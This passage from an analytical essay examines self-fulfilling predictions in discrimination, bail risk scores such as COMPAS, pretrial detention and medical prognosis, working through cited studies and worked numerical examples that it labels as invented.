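Accepting workers with unclear test results rewards training, but accepting those who fail rewards going without it, so the outcome depends on how much of each the rule requires. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that the preference will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training would be a poor investment for the average worker even under the standard that rewards it most. In the examples, training costs $5,000 on average and is worth at most $4,000 when the job is worth $5,000, or at most $8,000 when the job is worth $10,000.

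A preference for B can also widen a gap that stereotypes didn't cause. If B's members find training harder because they went to worse schools, and the standards for both groups are already low, a mild preference puts more of them into the demanding job but leads fewer of them to train.

Coate and Loury therefore recommend paying workers rather than employers in most cases. A bonus for members of B who get the demanding job makes training more attractive, whatever standard employers set. A large subsidy to employers may lead them to lower the standard so far that training is no longer worthwhile. But if employers give the job to nobody in B, no bonus will persuade anyone to train, and only a requirement to hire members of B might help.

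In the laboratory, subsidies to employers worked better than this warning suggests. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, set up simple labour markets in which firms came to discriminate, then paid the firms to hire the workers they had been avoiding. The payments practically eliminated discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. Coate and Loury had asked the harder question of whether the gains would last after the policy ended.

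### French cashiers and their managers

In Coate and Loury's model, workers respond to employers' beliefs over years, by training or not training. A manager's belief might also affect how well people work on a given day. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied this in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain, with data on 204 newly hired cashiers and 4,371 shifts. French law forbids asking workers about their ethnicity, so specialists in discrimination testing classified the cashiers by name. About 28% had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, and the researchers counted them as minority workers.

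The study used an implicit association test to measure managers' bias. A manager sorts words to the left or right of a screen as fast as possible. The words are French-sounding names, North African-sounding names, and adjectives for good or bad employees, such as "reliable" or "incompetent". In one round, North African names share a side with the negative adjectives, and in another, French names do. A manager who is faster when North African names go with the negative adjectives gets a higher bias score. By the usual thresholds, 66% of the managers who took the test had a moderate to severe bias against minorities, 20% had a slight one, about 9% had little or none, and 4% preferred minorities.

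The study depends on cashiers not choosing their managers. Senior cashiers could ask for particular shifts, but new ones could not. A computer program scheduled them to meet expected demand, and the chief cashier rarely changed its schedule. Glover and colleagues checked that new minority cashiers and other new cashiers worked with equally biased managers, at similar hours and on similar days.

They then compared each cashier's performance under more and less biased managers. Biased managers might also be worse at their jobs, so they measured how much more performance changed for minority cashiers than for their colleagues. They used the scheduled manager instead of the one who turned up, so that shifts a cashier missed still counted. The table gives the effect on minority cashiers of working with a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher.

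| | Effect of a more biased manager | Average for all cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | +1.0 percentage point | 1.6% of shifts |
| Time worked beyond the schedule | −3.3 minutes | about 0 |
| Articles scanned per minute | −0.28 | 18.5 |
| Time between customers | +1.2 seconds | 28.7 seconds |

The effect on absence is large compared with the average, and the firm could dismiss a new cashier who was absent more than three times. The effects on scanning and time between customers are small, at about 1.5% and 4%. Minority cashiers lost working time mainly because they stayed on less often after their shifts. Glover and colleagues estimate that removing managers' bias would raise minority cashiers' time at work, and so their pay, by 2.5%. These figures may be too low, because a person's score on the test can vary considerably from day to day.

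The average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile of all cashiers. On days spent mostly with unbiased managers, she ranked at the 79th and served 9% more customers than her colleagues. The ranking is rough, because few managers were unbiased and only 301 of their shifts had enough data to estimate the number of customers.

Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. That would also explain the missing overtime, since managers may not have asked them to stay. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more articles per minute under managers they later remembered. Open hostility doesn't seem to be the reason. Minority cashiers did not say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers,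 and biased managers asked them to clean less often, which is usually the least popular task.

Causation could partly run the other way. Managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts, so some might have become biased because minority cashiers disliked them and worked badly for them. Glover and colleagues think this unlikely, since the minority cashiers did not report disliking the biased managers. Minority cashiers may also have saved their effort for days with unbiased managers, in which case bias would shift their effort between days without reducing the total.

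The study's title slightly overstates its results. On shifts with biased managers, minority cashiers performed about as well as their colleagues, so even a biased manager's own experience gave her no reason to think them worse. The bias lowered their performance, but not enough to make the stereotype true. Glover and colleagues' explanation is that the firm probably hired minority applicants to a higher standard, having learned that they did less well than their qualifications suggested. If so, the prophecy was self-fulfilling among equally qualified applicants, but the stricter hiring hid this from anyone who compared the cashiers' average performance. Equal averages do not rule out this kind of loop.

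### Why observers blame the group

The people in these cases have accurate evidence but may still draw the wrong conclusion about its cause. Loury asks why they attribute the pattern to the group rather than to their own conduct.

These beliefs can persist partly because the people who hold them see too little of the evidence against them. A driver never meets the honest riders who have given up on taxis. An employer who rejects every applicant from group B with an unclear result never learns how many members of B would train if she accepted such applicants. A supermarket manager may know only what happens on her own shifts. The beliefs can persist without hostility towards the group.

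Loury imagines an observer who correctly notes that Black borrowers default more often, all else being equal, or that neighbourhoods tend to decline after Black residents move in. But the borrowers may default because lenders refuse them further credit in a crisis, and the neighbourhoods may decline because other residents panic and sell their homes too cheaply. If so, an observer who concludes that Black people are less responsible has mistaken a product of the whole system for a quality of the group. He is likely to persist in the mistake because the figures fit his belief, and unlikely to see any need for reform.

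Loury compares two differences between the sexes to show that people don't treat all disparities this way. Males are overrepresented among pupils who do well in mathematics and science, and also among people in jail. He argues that Americans see the gap in school as a sign that something is wrong with schools, but hardly ask why so many more males are in jail, because they tacitly assume that males are like that. People combine the statistic with an assumption about its cause, and that assumption determines whether they look for a problem in society. Loury believes that Americans are especially quick to blame the group when the group is Black. He calls this racial stigma, and in *Racial Stigma* he distinguishes it from discrimination, which concerns how people treat Black Americans rather than how they perceive them.

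His evidence for this is much thinner than his argument about taxis. Loury (2005), in *Racial stigma and its consequences*, discusses a survey by Sniderman and colleagues in which merely mentioning affirmative action made white respondents more likely to agree that "most blacks are lazy". Sniderman and colleagues concluded that dislike of the policy affected people's views about race. Loury suggests that stigma already affected how people saw the policy, and that a similar policy for another group might not provoke the same reaction. The survey result fits both explanations. An experiment could help separate them by varying which group a policy or a set of loan defaults involves, keeping the other details the same, and asking people to explain what they read.

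Correcting the mistake would not necessarily break the loop. Coate and Loury point out that the stereotype in their model can persist even if every employer understands exactly how it arose.

### What one driver can do

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest fare earns a driver $10 and a robbery costs him $200. If every driver stopped for the group, 2% of its riders would be robbers, and a driver would make $5.80 on the average pickup. But if only one driver decides to stop for them, the wait for a taxi hardly gets shorter, and the honest riders stay away. He faces an 8.4% chance that a rider is a robber and loses about $7.70 on the average pickup. He faces this risk even if he knows that drivers created it and wishes they hadn't.

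Coate and Loury make the same point about employers. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. If one employer lowers her standard for group B, workers in that group have almost no extra reason to train, and she just accepts more untrained workers. In their view, ending the stereotype requires employers to act together or the government to intervene.

This defends the individual driver well, but drivers collectively less well. Suppose the number of riders who give up falls in proportion to the share of drivers who stop, so that if half the drivers stop, 40% of honest riders and 5% of robbers give up. Stopping then becomes profitable once about 22% of drivers do it. After that, each driver who joins in reduces the risk for the others. A company with a quarter of the city's taxis could therefore end the pattern by telling its own drivers to stop, and it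 would make money once the honest riders came back. Until then, its drivers would bear the higher risk, and so would all the city's drivers if a law required them to stop.

The defence also fails when a decision-maker's own conduct produces the pattern. Coate and Loury describe a firm whose new employees must spend their early years learning how things work and getting to know colleagues before they are suitable for promotion. If the firm expects little of one group and rarely promotes its members, they have less reason to make that effort. A firm that understood this could try different promotion standards and see whether the group's performance changed. The supermarket managers could also act alone, because each minority cashier's performance varied with the manager on duty.

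## Bail: scores, detention and unseen outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court may release him on a promise to return, or it may set bail, a sum he gets back if he appears when ordered. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016; published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2017) cites an estimate that 467,500 people were awaiting trial in local jails in mid-2014. Evidence suggests that most such people are in jail because they can't afford their bail.

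A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or get arrested again, usually from facts such as age and criminal record. The judge can ignore the score, but a high one may lead to a higher bail, and a defendant who can't pay it goes to jail. No one can then observe what he would have done if released, which is a selection effect. Jail may also change what he does after he gets out, which is an outcome effect.

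### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known risk score is COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant). Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it when setting bail. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years, the same benchmark Northpointe used.

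Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years. The score was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate for white defendants, and it more often gave low scores to white defendants who went on to reoffend. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score after adjustment for age, gender, criminal history and actual reoffending.

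In a technical report disputing the analysis, Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied that COMPAS had "predictive parity", meaning that high scorers were about equally likely to have a new arrest whatever their race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, criminal justice researchers outside the company, also defended the score as equally predictive for both groups. These replies and ProPublica's figures can all be correct. Black defendants in the Broward data had new arrests more often than white defendants, and when base rates differ, a score that is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

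Northpointe and ProPublica were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, so Northpointe's figure is relevant to her. ProPublica's measure is closer to what a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know, which is how likely he is to get a high score anyway. Someone can object to the unequal errors and still accept that the score is calibrated and that the groups' arrest rates differ.

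The outcome in this dispute, though, was a new arrest or charge, not a new crime. It included offences such as driving with an expired licence, which police mostly discover by stopping people. As with drug crime in Oakland, heavier policing of one group would raise that group's recorded rate.

The bail decision can itself affect whether a later offence is recorded. Heaton and colleagues imagine two similar defendants. One is held in jail and pleads guilty, while the other is released, enters a treatment programme and has the charge dismissed. Police later arrest both on equally weak evidence. The prosecutor charges the first because he has a conviction and lets the second go, so only the first has a new offence on his record, even though both behaved the same way.

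### Outcomes the court never sees

A court can see how a defendant behaves on release only if it releases him. In this invented example, groups A and B are identical. Each has 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would be arrested again before trial if the court released everyone. The court detains the 500 riskiest members of A but only the 100 riskiest members of B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
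| Released | 500 | 900 |
| New arrests among those released | 75, or 15% | 225, or 25% |
| Detained | 500 | 100 |
| New arrests if the court had released them too | 225, or 45% | 75, or 75% |
| Rate if the court released everyone | 30% | 30% |

In the court's records, B appears to be the more dangerous group, by 25% to 15%. The whole difference comes from the court's decisions, which make the group it treated more harshly look safer. Anyone who cites released defendants' arrest rates as facts about whole groups could therefore be wrong in either direction. The bias is smaller if the court mainly detains poor people rather than dangerous people, because the defendants it releases are then more like those it detains.

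Retraining the score on released defendants corrects it when it underestimates the risk of a certain kind of defendant, because the court releases them and their arrests show up in the next round of data. If the score overestimates the risk, the court detains them and never learns that they would have stayed out of trouble. A score that wrongly treated everyone without a telephone as dangerous could therefore keep making that mistake indefinitely.

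Real courts are less strict than this. Judges depart from the scores, and some high scorers can pay their bail. ProPublica could check the high scorers in Broward County only because many of them were free for at least part of the two years.

### What strict and lenient judges reveal

Disagreements between judges also help to recover the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns cases to two judges, so that each gets 100 comparable defendants (the numbers are again invented). The strict judge releases 60, and 9 of them are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 90, and 21 are arrested again. The lenient judge's 30 additional releases led to 12 additional arrests, so about 40% of the defendants on whom the judges disagree would be arrested again if released.

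The rate is 15% in the strict judge's records and 23% in the lenient judge's. For the whole group, it must be between 21% and 31%, depending on how many of the last ten defendants would be arrested again. If half of them would, it's 26%. A court with more judges could plot arrests against release rates and extend the line to a release rate of 100%, though the estimate becomes less reliable the further the line extends beyond the data.

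The method makes two assumptions besides random assignment. First, the strict judge must not release anyone the lenient judge would detain, since otherwise the additional 30 would not be a well-defined group. Second, the judge must affect new arrests only through release. If lenient judges also order more drug treatment, for example, the comparison mixes the effects of release and treatment.

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used differences between judges to test for discrimination. They compared Black and white defendants who were released but whom a slightly stricter judge would have detained. If judges applied the same standard to everyone, these two groups would misbehave equally often before trial. In Miami and Philadelphia, the white defendants misbehaved more often, which implies that judges accepted more risk from them. Arnold and colleagues suggest that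 judges overestimated how dangerous Black defendants were. Comparing all released defendants could not show whether judges applied the same standard, because the groups may contain different proportions of very safe people.

### Retraining when some outcomes are missing

The theory of performative prediction described in the section on loans assumes that the forecaster eventually sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption. A selective label is an outcome recorded only for people a decision-maker accepted, such as defendants a court released.

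They prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would produce, even if the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour. In a bail version of the small example they use in the proof, there are two kinds of defendant and the score has a single weight. Raising the weight lowers the predicted risk for the first kind and raises it by the same amount for the second. All the defendants would behave well if released, but only 10% are of the first kind.

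With complete data, the best weight is zero, which treats everyone alike, and the court releases them all. But if the court starts with any positive weight, it releases only the first kind. They all behave well, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum, which gives the other 90% the highest risk estimate the model can produce. Few real scores are this crude, and a model that could raise everyone's estimated safety at once could more easily avoid the error. But the example shows that a perfect record among released defendants is no evidence that the court was right to detain the others.

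Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. The forecaster uses similar people whose outcomes are known to set a range for the risk of each rejected person, such as a detained defendant. The forecaster then chooses the model that performs best when the missing outcomes are about as unfavourable to it as those ranges allow. Suppose a released defendant has a 20% risk, and risk can change by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two people. A detained defendant one unit away must then have a risk between 5% and 35%.

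This limits how far the model can drift. Suppose that missing outcomes move each retrained model by at most κ from where complete data would have put it, and that retraining on complete data multiplies the distance to the stable model by η, which is less than 1. Old errors shrink while new ones arrive, so the long-run distance is at most

κ/(1 − η).

If η is 0.5, as in the first loan example, the missing outcomes can leave the model at most 2κ from the stable one. This limit shrinks as the decision-maker accepts more people or narrows the ranges.

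In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, the ranges for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points on average. The cautious method came closer to the stable model than any alternative. A method that reused data from earlier models did barely better than training on accepted applicants alone, so adding more data of the same kind does not solve the problem.

The weak point is the limit on how fast risk changes between similar people. If the decision-maker follows a strict cut-off, nobody can estimate that limit from the accepted cases alone, because risk might jump just beyond the cut-off. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small number of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random. Few courts would release defendants at random, but randomly assigning cases to judges who disagree about whom to release gives some of the same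 information. The main experiments also assume that a decision doesn't change the probability of repayment for someone with given characteristics, and the equivalent assumption is doubtful for bail.

### What detention does to later crime and work

A defendant in jail can't burgle a house, so detention prevents some offences while it lasts. But he can lose his job or home after even a few days in jail, and he may make friends there who draw him into crime. He may also find jail worse than he expected and take care not to return. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

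Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants who happened to get strict or lenient bail judges. Miller (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, notes that their data came from Philadelphia and Miami. Detention made conviction more likely and reduced earnings, receipt of public benefits and employment in the formal economy. Dobbie and colleagues think that jail weakened defendants' position in plea negotiations, and that the resulting convictions hurt their job prospects. Detention had no net effect on future crime, which could mean that it didn't affect crime at all, or that it prevented about as many offences at first as it caused later.

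Heaton and colleagues reached a different result for crime in Harris County, Texas, where more than half of misdemeanour defendants stayed in jail before trial. They compared detained and released defendants with the same bail amount, adjusting for the charge, criminal record, demographics, postcode and signs of poverty. The detained defendants were 14 percentage points (25%) more likely to be convicted and 17 points more likely to be sentenced to jail.

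For about the first 19 days after the bail hearing, detained defendants picked up fewer new misdemeanour charges than similar released ones. By day 30 they had more. New felony charges took a few months to follow the same pattern. The estimates for 10,000 misdemeanour defendants over 18 months are:

| | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| New misdemeanour charges | 2,800 | 3,400 |
| New felony charges | 1,300 | 1,700 |

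These differences may not all come from detention. When two defendants have the same bail and only one pays it, the one who pays may have relatives who lend him money and also help him stay out of trouble. Heaton and colleagues therefore also compared defendants by the day of their hearing, which is more random than who pays bail. Defendants with a hearing on Thursday were more likely to get out than those with one on Tuesday or Wednesday, apparently because people can raise bail money more easily near the weekend. This comparison supported the results on convictions. The estimate for felony charges was a 15% increase, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 59% decrease to a 219% increase, which is too wide to show whether detention raises or lowers them.

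Heaton and colleagues cite a working paper by Mueller-Smith, also on Harris County, which used random assignment to judges and found that jailing misdemeanour defendants made a new misdemeanour charge 6 percentage points more likely and a new felony charge 6.7 points more likely. These estimates cover incarceration in general, not only detention before trial. Heaton and colleagues also cite two older studies, by Kling and by Loeffler, that found no such effect of imprisonment.

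Differences in how long people stay in jail may partly explain the disagreement with Dobbie and colleagues. Half of the detained defendants in Harris County had a judgment within three days, compared with 125 days for those who paid bail. Such short stays prevent few offences but can still make someone lose a job. Detention that lasts for months prevents more crime, which could offset a later increase. The Philadelphia and Miami study has the stronger design, so an increase in crime is less certain than the harm to employment and the rise in convictions. Detention did not reduce crime over the whole follow-up period in either study. But comparisons between judges cannot measure the effect of detaining defendants so dangerous that every judge detains them.

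### Can a risk score produce the crime it predicts?

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) argue that risk scores may be self-fulfilling. They imagine Tyler, an 18-year-old first offender whom a judge sends to prison for five years because of his high score. A cellmate extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and within six months of his release he kills a man while committing a robbery. The score turned out to be accurate, but Tyler would not have killed anyone if the judge had given him probation.

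The argument holds only if scores affect sentences and prison affects later crime. On the first link, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court refused him probation partly because COMPAS and other tools rated him a high risk. The court later said it would have passed the same sentence without the score. They reply that the court should also have asked whether a lower score would have changed the sentence.

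Ordinary tests of a score would miss the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prison raises the chance of reoffending from 30% to 40%, and that judges wrongly believe blue-haired defendants are dangerous. They imprison 60% of them and 20% of everyone else. The reoffending rates are then 36% for blue-haired people and 32% for others, so a developer who studies the records will find that blue hair predicts crime. The difference vanishes if she compares prisoners only with other prisoners and people on probation only with each other, whereas a trait such as membership of a violent extremist group might still predict crime. In practice, these comparisons can mislead if judges imprison blue-haired people on weaker evidence, because blue-haired prisoners may then be less dangerous than other prisoners for reasons that the records don't show.

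Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use this to show that the loop is possible, and they don't claim to have found a real case. The evidence for the first link is moderate. Judges often depart from the scores, and research cited in the paper suggests that they use the scores more to reduce sentences for low-risk defendants than to increase sentences for high-risk ones. A low score that keeps someone out of prison could also prevent later crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen acknowledge that a judge's unaided hunch can be self-fulfilling in the same way, and is harder to examine than a score.

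The second link is uncertain for short detention, and the Harris County figures suggest a modest effect even if detention caused the entire difference. They imply 41 new charges per 100 released defendants and 51 per 100 detained ones. If two groups would behave identically when released, but the court detained 60% of one and 30% of the other, the first would have 47 new charges per 100 people and the second 44. Detention would have created a real but small difference between the groups, so a much larger gap in arrests would need another explanation.

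Detention can also make a score self-negating if the follow-up is short. In Harris County, detained people had fewer new charges than similar released people during the first two weeks, so a test that ended then would have made high scores look too pessimistic. By 18 months the detained people had more new charges, so detention would have helped high scores come true. If a score predicts only arrests before trial, keeping people in jail until trial can't make it come true. COMPAS's two-year window leaves more time for detention to have that effect.

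The effect may build up over several arrests, because detention raises the chance of conviction and risk scores commonly count past convictions. A detained defendant can therefore get a higher score the next time police arrest him, even if jail did not change his behaviour. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study in which adolescents had more antisocial attitudes, behaviour and peers after each arrest or conviction. Risk assessments use these factors, among others, to predict the next arrest. The study tracked which came first, but something else in the adolescents' lives might have caused both the arrests or convictions and the changes that followed.

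Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want risk tools to give a separate forecast for each possible decision, such as a 40% risk after prison and a 30% risk on probation. Lenders could similarly forecast the risk of default at each interest rate. A judge who saw both numbers would know that part of the risk came from her choice. To estimate both risks, developers would need outcomes for similar defendants whom judges had treated differently, so they would have to rely on judges who disagree.

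## Medicine: accurate prognoses that do harm

A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. A hospital has the same problem when doctors stop treating a patient because they expect him to do badly. The two examples here, coma after cardiac arrest and radiotherapy for cancer, involve no stereotype about race or sex, so it is easier to see what an accurate forecast is worth by itself.

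### When a poor prognosis ends treatment

Patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest usually reach intensive care in a coma, because their brains have gone without oxygen. Over the next few days, doctors try to estimate the damage. One test checks whether electrical pulses to a nerve in the arm produce a response in the brain. If the results are bad, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support because they fear the patient would survive with a quality of life he would never have accepted. He then dies, and his death counts as the poor outcome that the doctors predicted.

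Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, think that withdrawal can be highly reasonable in such a case, but they worry more about what doctors can learn from it. Some of these patients would have done badly on continued treatment too. Mertens and colleagues call the forecast operative for these patients, because it affected how they died but not whether they had a poor outcome. Others would have recovered, and for them the forecast was transformative, because it changed the outcome. Once life support has stopped, the two kinds of death look the same.

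Suppose that 100 patients have a bad test result and that 10 of them would recover if treatment continued (these numbers are invented). If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, the test appears to be right about all of them, when it was right about only 90.

The error can also make a better test look worse. Suppose researchers try a perfect new test on the same 100 patients without showing the results to the doctors. It correctly gives the ten a good prognosis. But the doctors rely on the old test and withdraw life support, so the ten die and the study records ten errors for the new test. Researchers who adjust the new test to fit these records will build the old test's errors into it. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one of the old tests, the nerve test, which means it would give a poor prognosis to about one in thirteen of the patients who would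 recover.

### Why these mistakes stay hidden

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call a prediction self-fulfilling if someone finds it credible enough to use, and using it brings about the predicted outcome. Such a prediction counts even if the outcome would have happened anyway, just as a careless bonfire can cause a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. But if doctors planned to withdraw a patient's life support because of a forecast that he would die, and he died of a second cardiac arrest an hour before they did so, the forecast would not be self-fulfilling, because it would have guaranteed his death without causing it.

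King and Mertens argue that such predictions are unusually hard to correct because they produce "errors without error signals". They imagine two police captains who receive crime forecasts that a software bug has made random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem to work. The other uses the forecasts only to assign difficult shifts and leaves the number of patrols in each area unchanged. She finds no more crime in the hotspots than anywhere else and starts asking what is wrong with the software.

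They think most self-fulfilling predictions come from people who don't realise they are influencing what they predict. The coma case is different, because everyone involved knows that withdrawing life support will lead to death. Even so, a doctor who has seen a test "confirmed" in fifty such cases may come to trust it more, although those deaths are no evidence either way about the test's accuracy.

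The doctor will see plenty of mistakes in the other direction, when a good prognosis turns out wrong. The patient stays on treatment and may survive in a condition that distresses everyone who knew him. Mertens and colleagues worry that doctors who see only this kind of mistake will gradually become more pessimistic.

### How often withdrawal precedes death

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,391 comatose patients admitted to one American centre between 2010 and 2022. It excluded patients whose treatment ended solely because of an advance directive. Of the 1,677 who died, 867 (52%) did so after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, and doctors may have held back some treatments in those cases too. The remaining 246 met the criteria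 for brain death.

Among deaths from brain injury alone, the share can be much higher. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023) reports that almost all such deaths followed withdrawal of care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

Half of the withdrawals of life support in Elmer and colleagues' data happened within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. Of the patients who regained consciousness and left hospital alive, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake. Late waking may be more common than this suggests, because a patient whose life support ended on the second day had no chance to wake later.

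To estimate how many of the dead might have recovered, Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 deaths other than brain deaths. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more. This figure is easy to overinterpret, because 1% is a low bar and the cases include the deaths from organ failure. The median estimate was below 1%. At least one expert gave a chance of 10% or more in 14% of cases, and every expert on the case did so in only 18 cases.

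So the experts thought that withdrawal had deprived some patients of a real chance, but probably not most of them. Nobody can check these estimates, though. The experts knew that the patients had died, and many had presumably learned to judge which cases are hopeless in hospitals that withdraw treatment from such cases. They also disagreed in nearly half the cases about whether the chance was below 1%.

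### Patients whose treatment continued

Better evidence comes from patients who stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 patients in eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after their arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, which ranged from no symptoms to moderate disability.

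Some of those 33 had shown bad signs in the first week. Of those tested, 5 of 29 had no pupil or corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had a highly malignant pattern of brain waves. A doctor who relied on either sign alone would have been wrong about them. When the hospitals repeated the reflex test in the second week, such errors fell to 1 in 33. No patient with at least two bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. This supports the current guidelines, which tell doctors to combine several tests, although in a sample this small a test with an error rate of a few per cent could easily show no errors.

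German hospitals do withdraw life support, and Goetze and colleagues had to exclude 39 patients for that reason. Those 39 had test results at least as bad as those of patients who later had poor outcomes, so most of them would probably not have recovered. But this comparison relies on the tests whose accuracy is in doubt.

*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021) also suggests that the effect is limited. It describes patients who stayed on treatment despite poor findings and left hospital in a coma or an unresponsive state. None of them made an unexpected late recovery. But they had already failed to wake in hospital, so their cases can't show how many patients would have woken in the second week if doctors had not stopped treatment in the first week.

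The ideal test would be in a place where doctors hardly ever withdraw life support. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* (2023) notes that some studies come from countries and communities that reject limits on treatment for cultural, legal or religious reasons. Mertens and colleagues recommend working with researchers in such places. They cite ProNeCA, a multicentre study from a setting where withdrawal is less common, which reported that brain scans and electrical tests accurately predicted poor outcomes within 24 hours. Even there, Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who expect a patient to do badly may treat him less intensively. Mertens and colleagues add that intensive care may be worse or resources scarcer in such places.

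### A model that withholds radiotherapy from the wrong patients

A forecast can also do harm without leading directly to death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the people it was helping.

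The numbers in this version are invented. The hospital has 100 patients of each kind, and treats only those with a forecast above 60%.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 70% | 20% |
| Model's forecast, from old records | 70% | 50% |
| Radiotherapy once the model is in use | yes | no |
| Survivors before the model | 70 | 50 |
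| Survivors after the model | 70 | 20 |

Deaths rise from 80 to 110, yet the model now seems to work better if the hospital judges it by discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the patients with the worse forecast now do much worse than the others.

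Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this under the following assumptions:

- There are two kinds of patients, one treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't, and one outcome that either happens or doesn't. Each kind of patient includes some who have the outcome and some who don't.
- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- Once the model is in use, doctors treat only the kind of patient whose forecast is above a cut-off.
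- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the predicted outcome is survival and the treatment never reduces it for either kind of patient, the AUC cannot fall when doctors start using the model. The model can still do harm, as it does in the example, by leading doctors to stop a treatment that was helping one kind of patient. This holds however well the model ranked patients in the old records, so a successful validation study does not protect against this harm.

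The AUC can rise or fall because a treatment works. If nobody had received a useful treatment before, and doctors began giving it to patients with good forecasts, those patients would do better and the gap between the groups would widen, raising the AUC. Now suppose that a model puts 100 people at a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 at 10%, and that doctors give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The drug's success lowers the AUC from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that looked only at the AUC might scrap the model.

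The radiotherapy policy is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Their simulations suggest that the problem can occur without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them a harmful model's AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do make real decisions of this type in small cell lung cancer, where they use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. The simulations can't show whether any such score has harmed patients in this way.

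### Calibrated before and after

Calibration would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' other main result concerns a model that passes this check both before and after doctors start using it. For each kind of patient,

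change in survival rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment.

The change in treatment is 1 if doctors start treating that kind of patient, −1 if they stop and 0 if they continue as before. For fast-growing tumours, survival changes by −1 × 30 points, a fall of 30 points. If a forecast is exactly right both before and after doctors start using it, the survival rate can't have changed. So for each kind of patient, either doctors treat them as before or the treatment has no effect on survival. The proof again assumes two kinds of patients in an unchanged mix, and a model whose forecasts lead doctors to treat one kind and not the other.

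Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Such calibration shows only that the predicted outcome didn't change. If the hospital had instead used the forecasts to withhold radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have stayed calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them.

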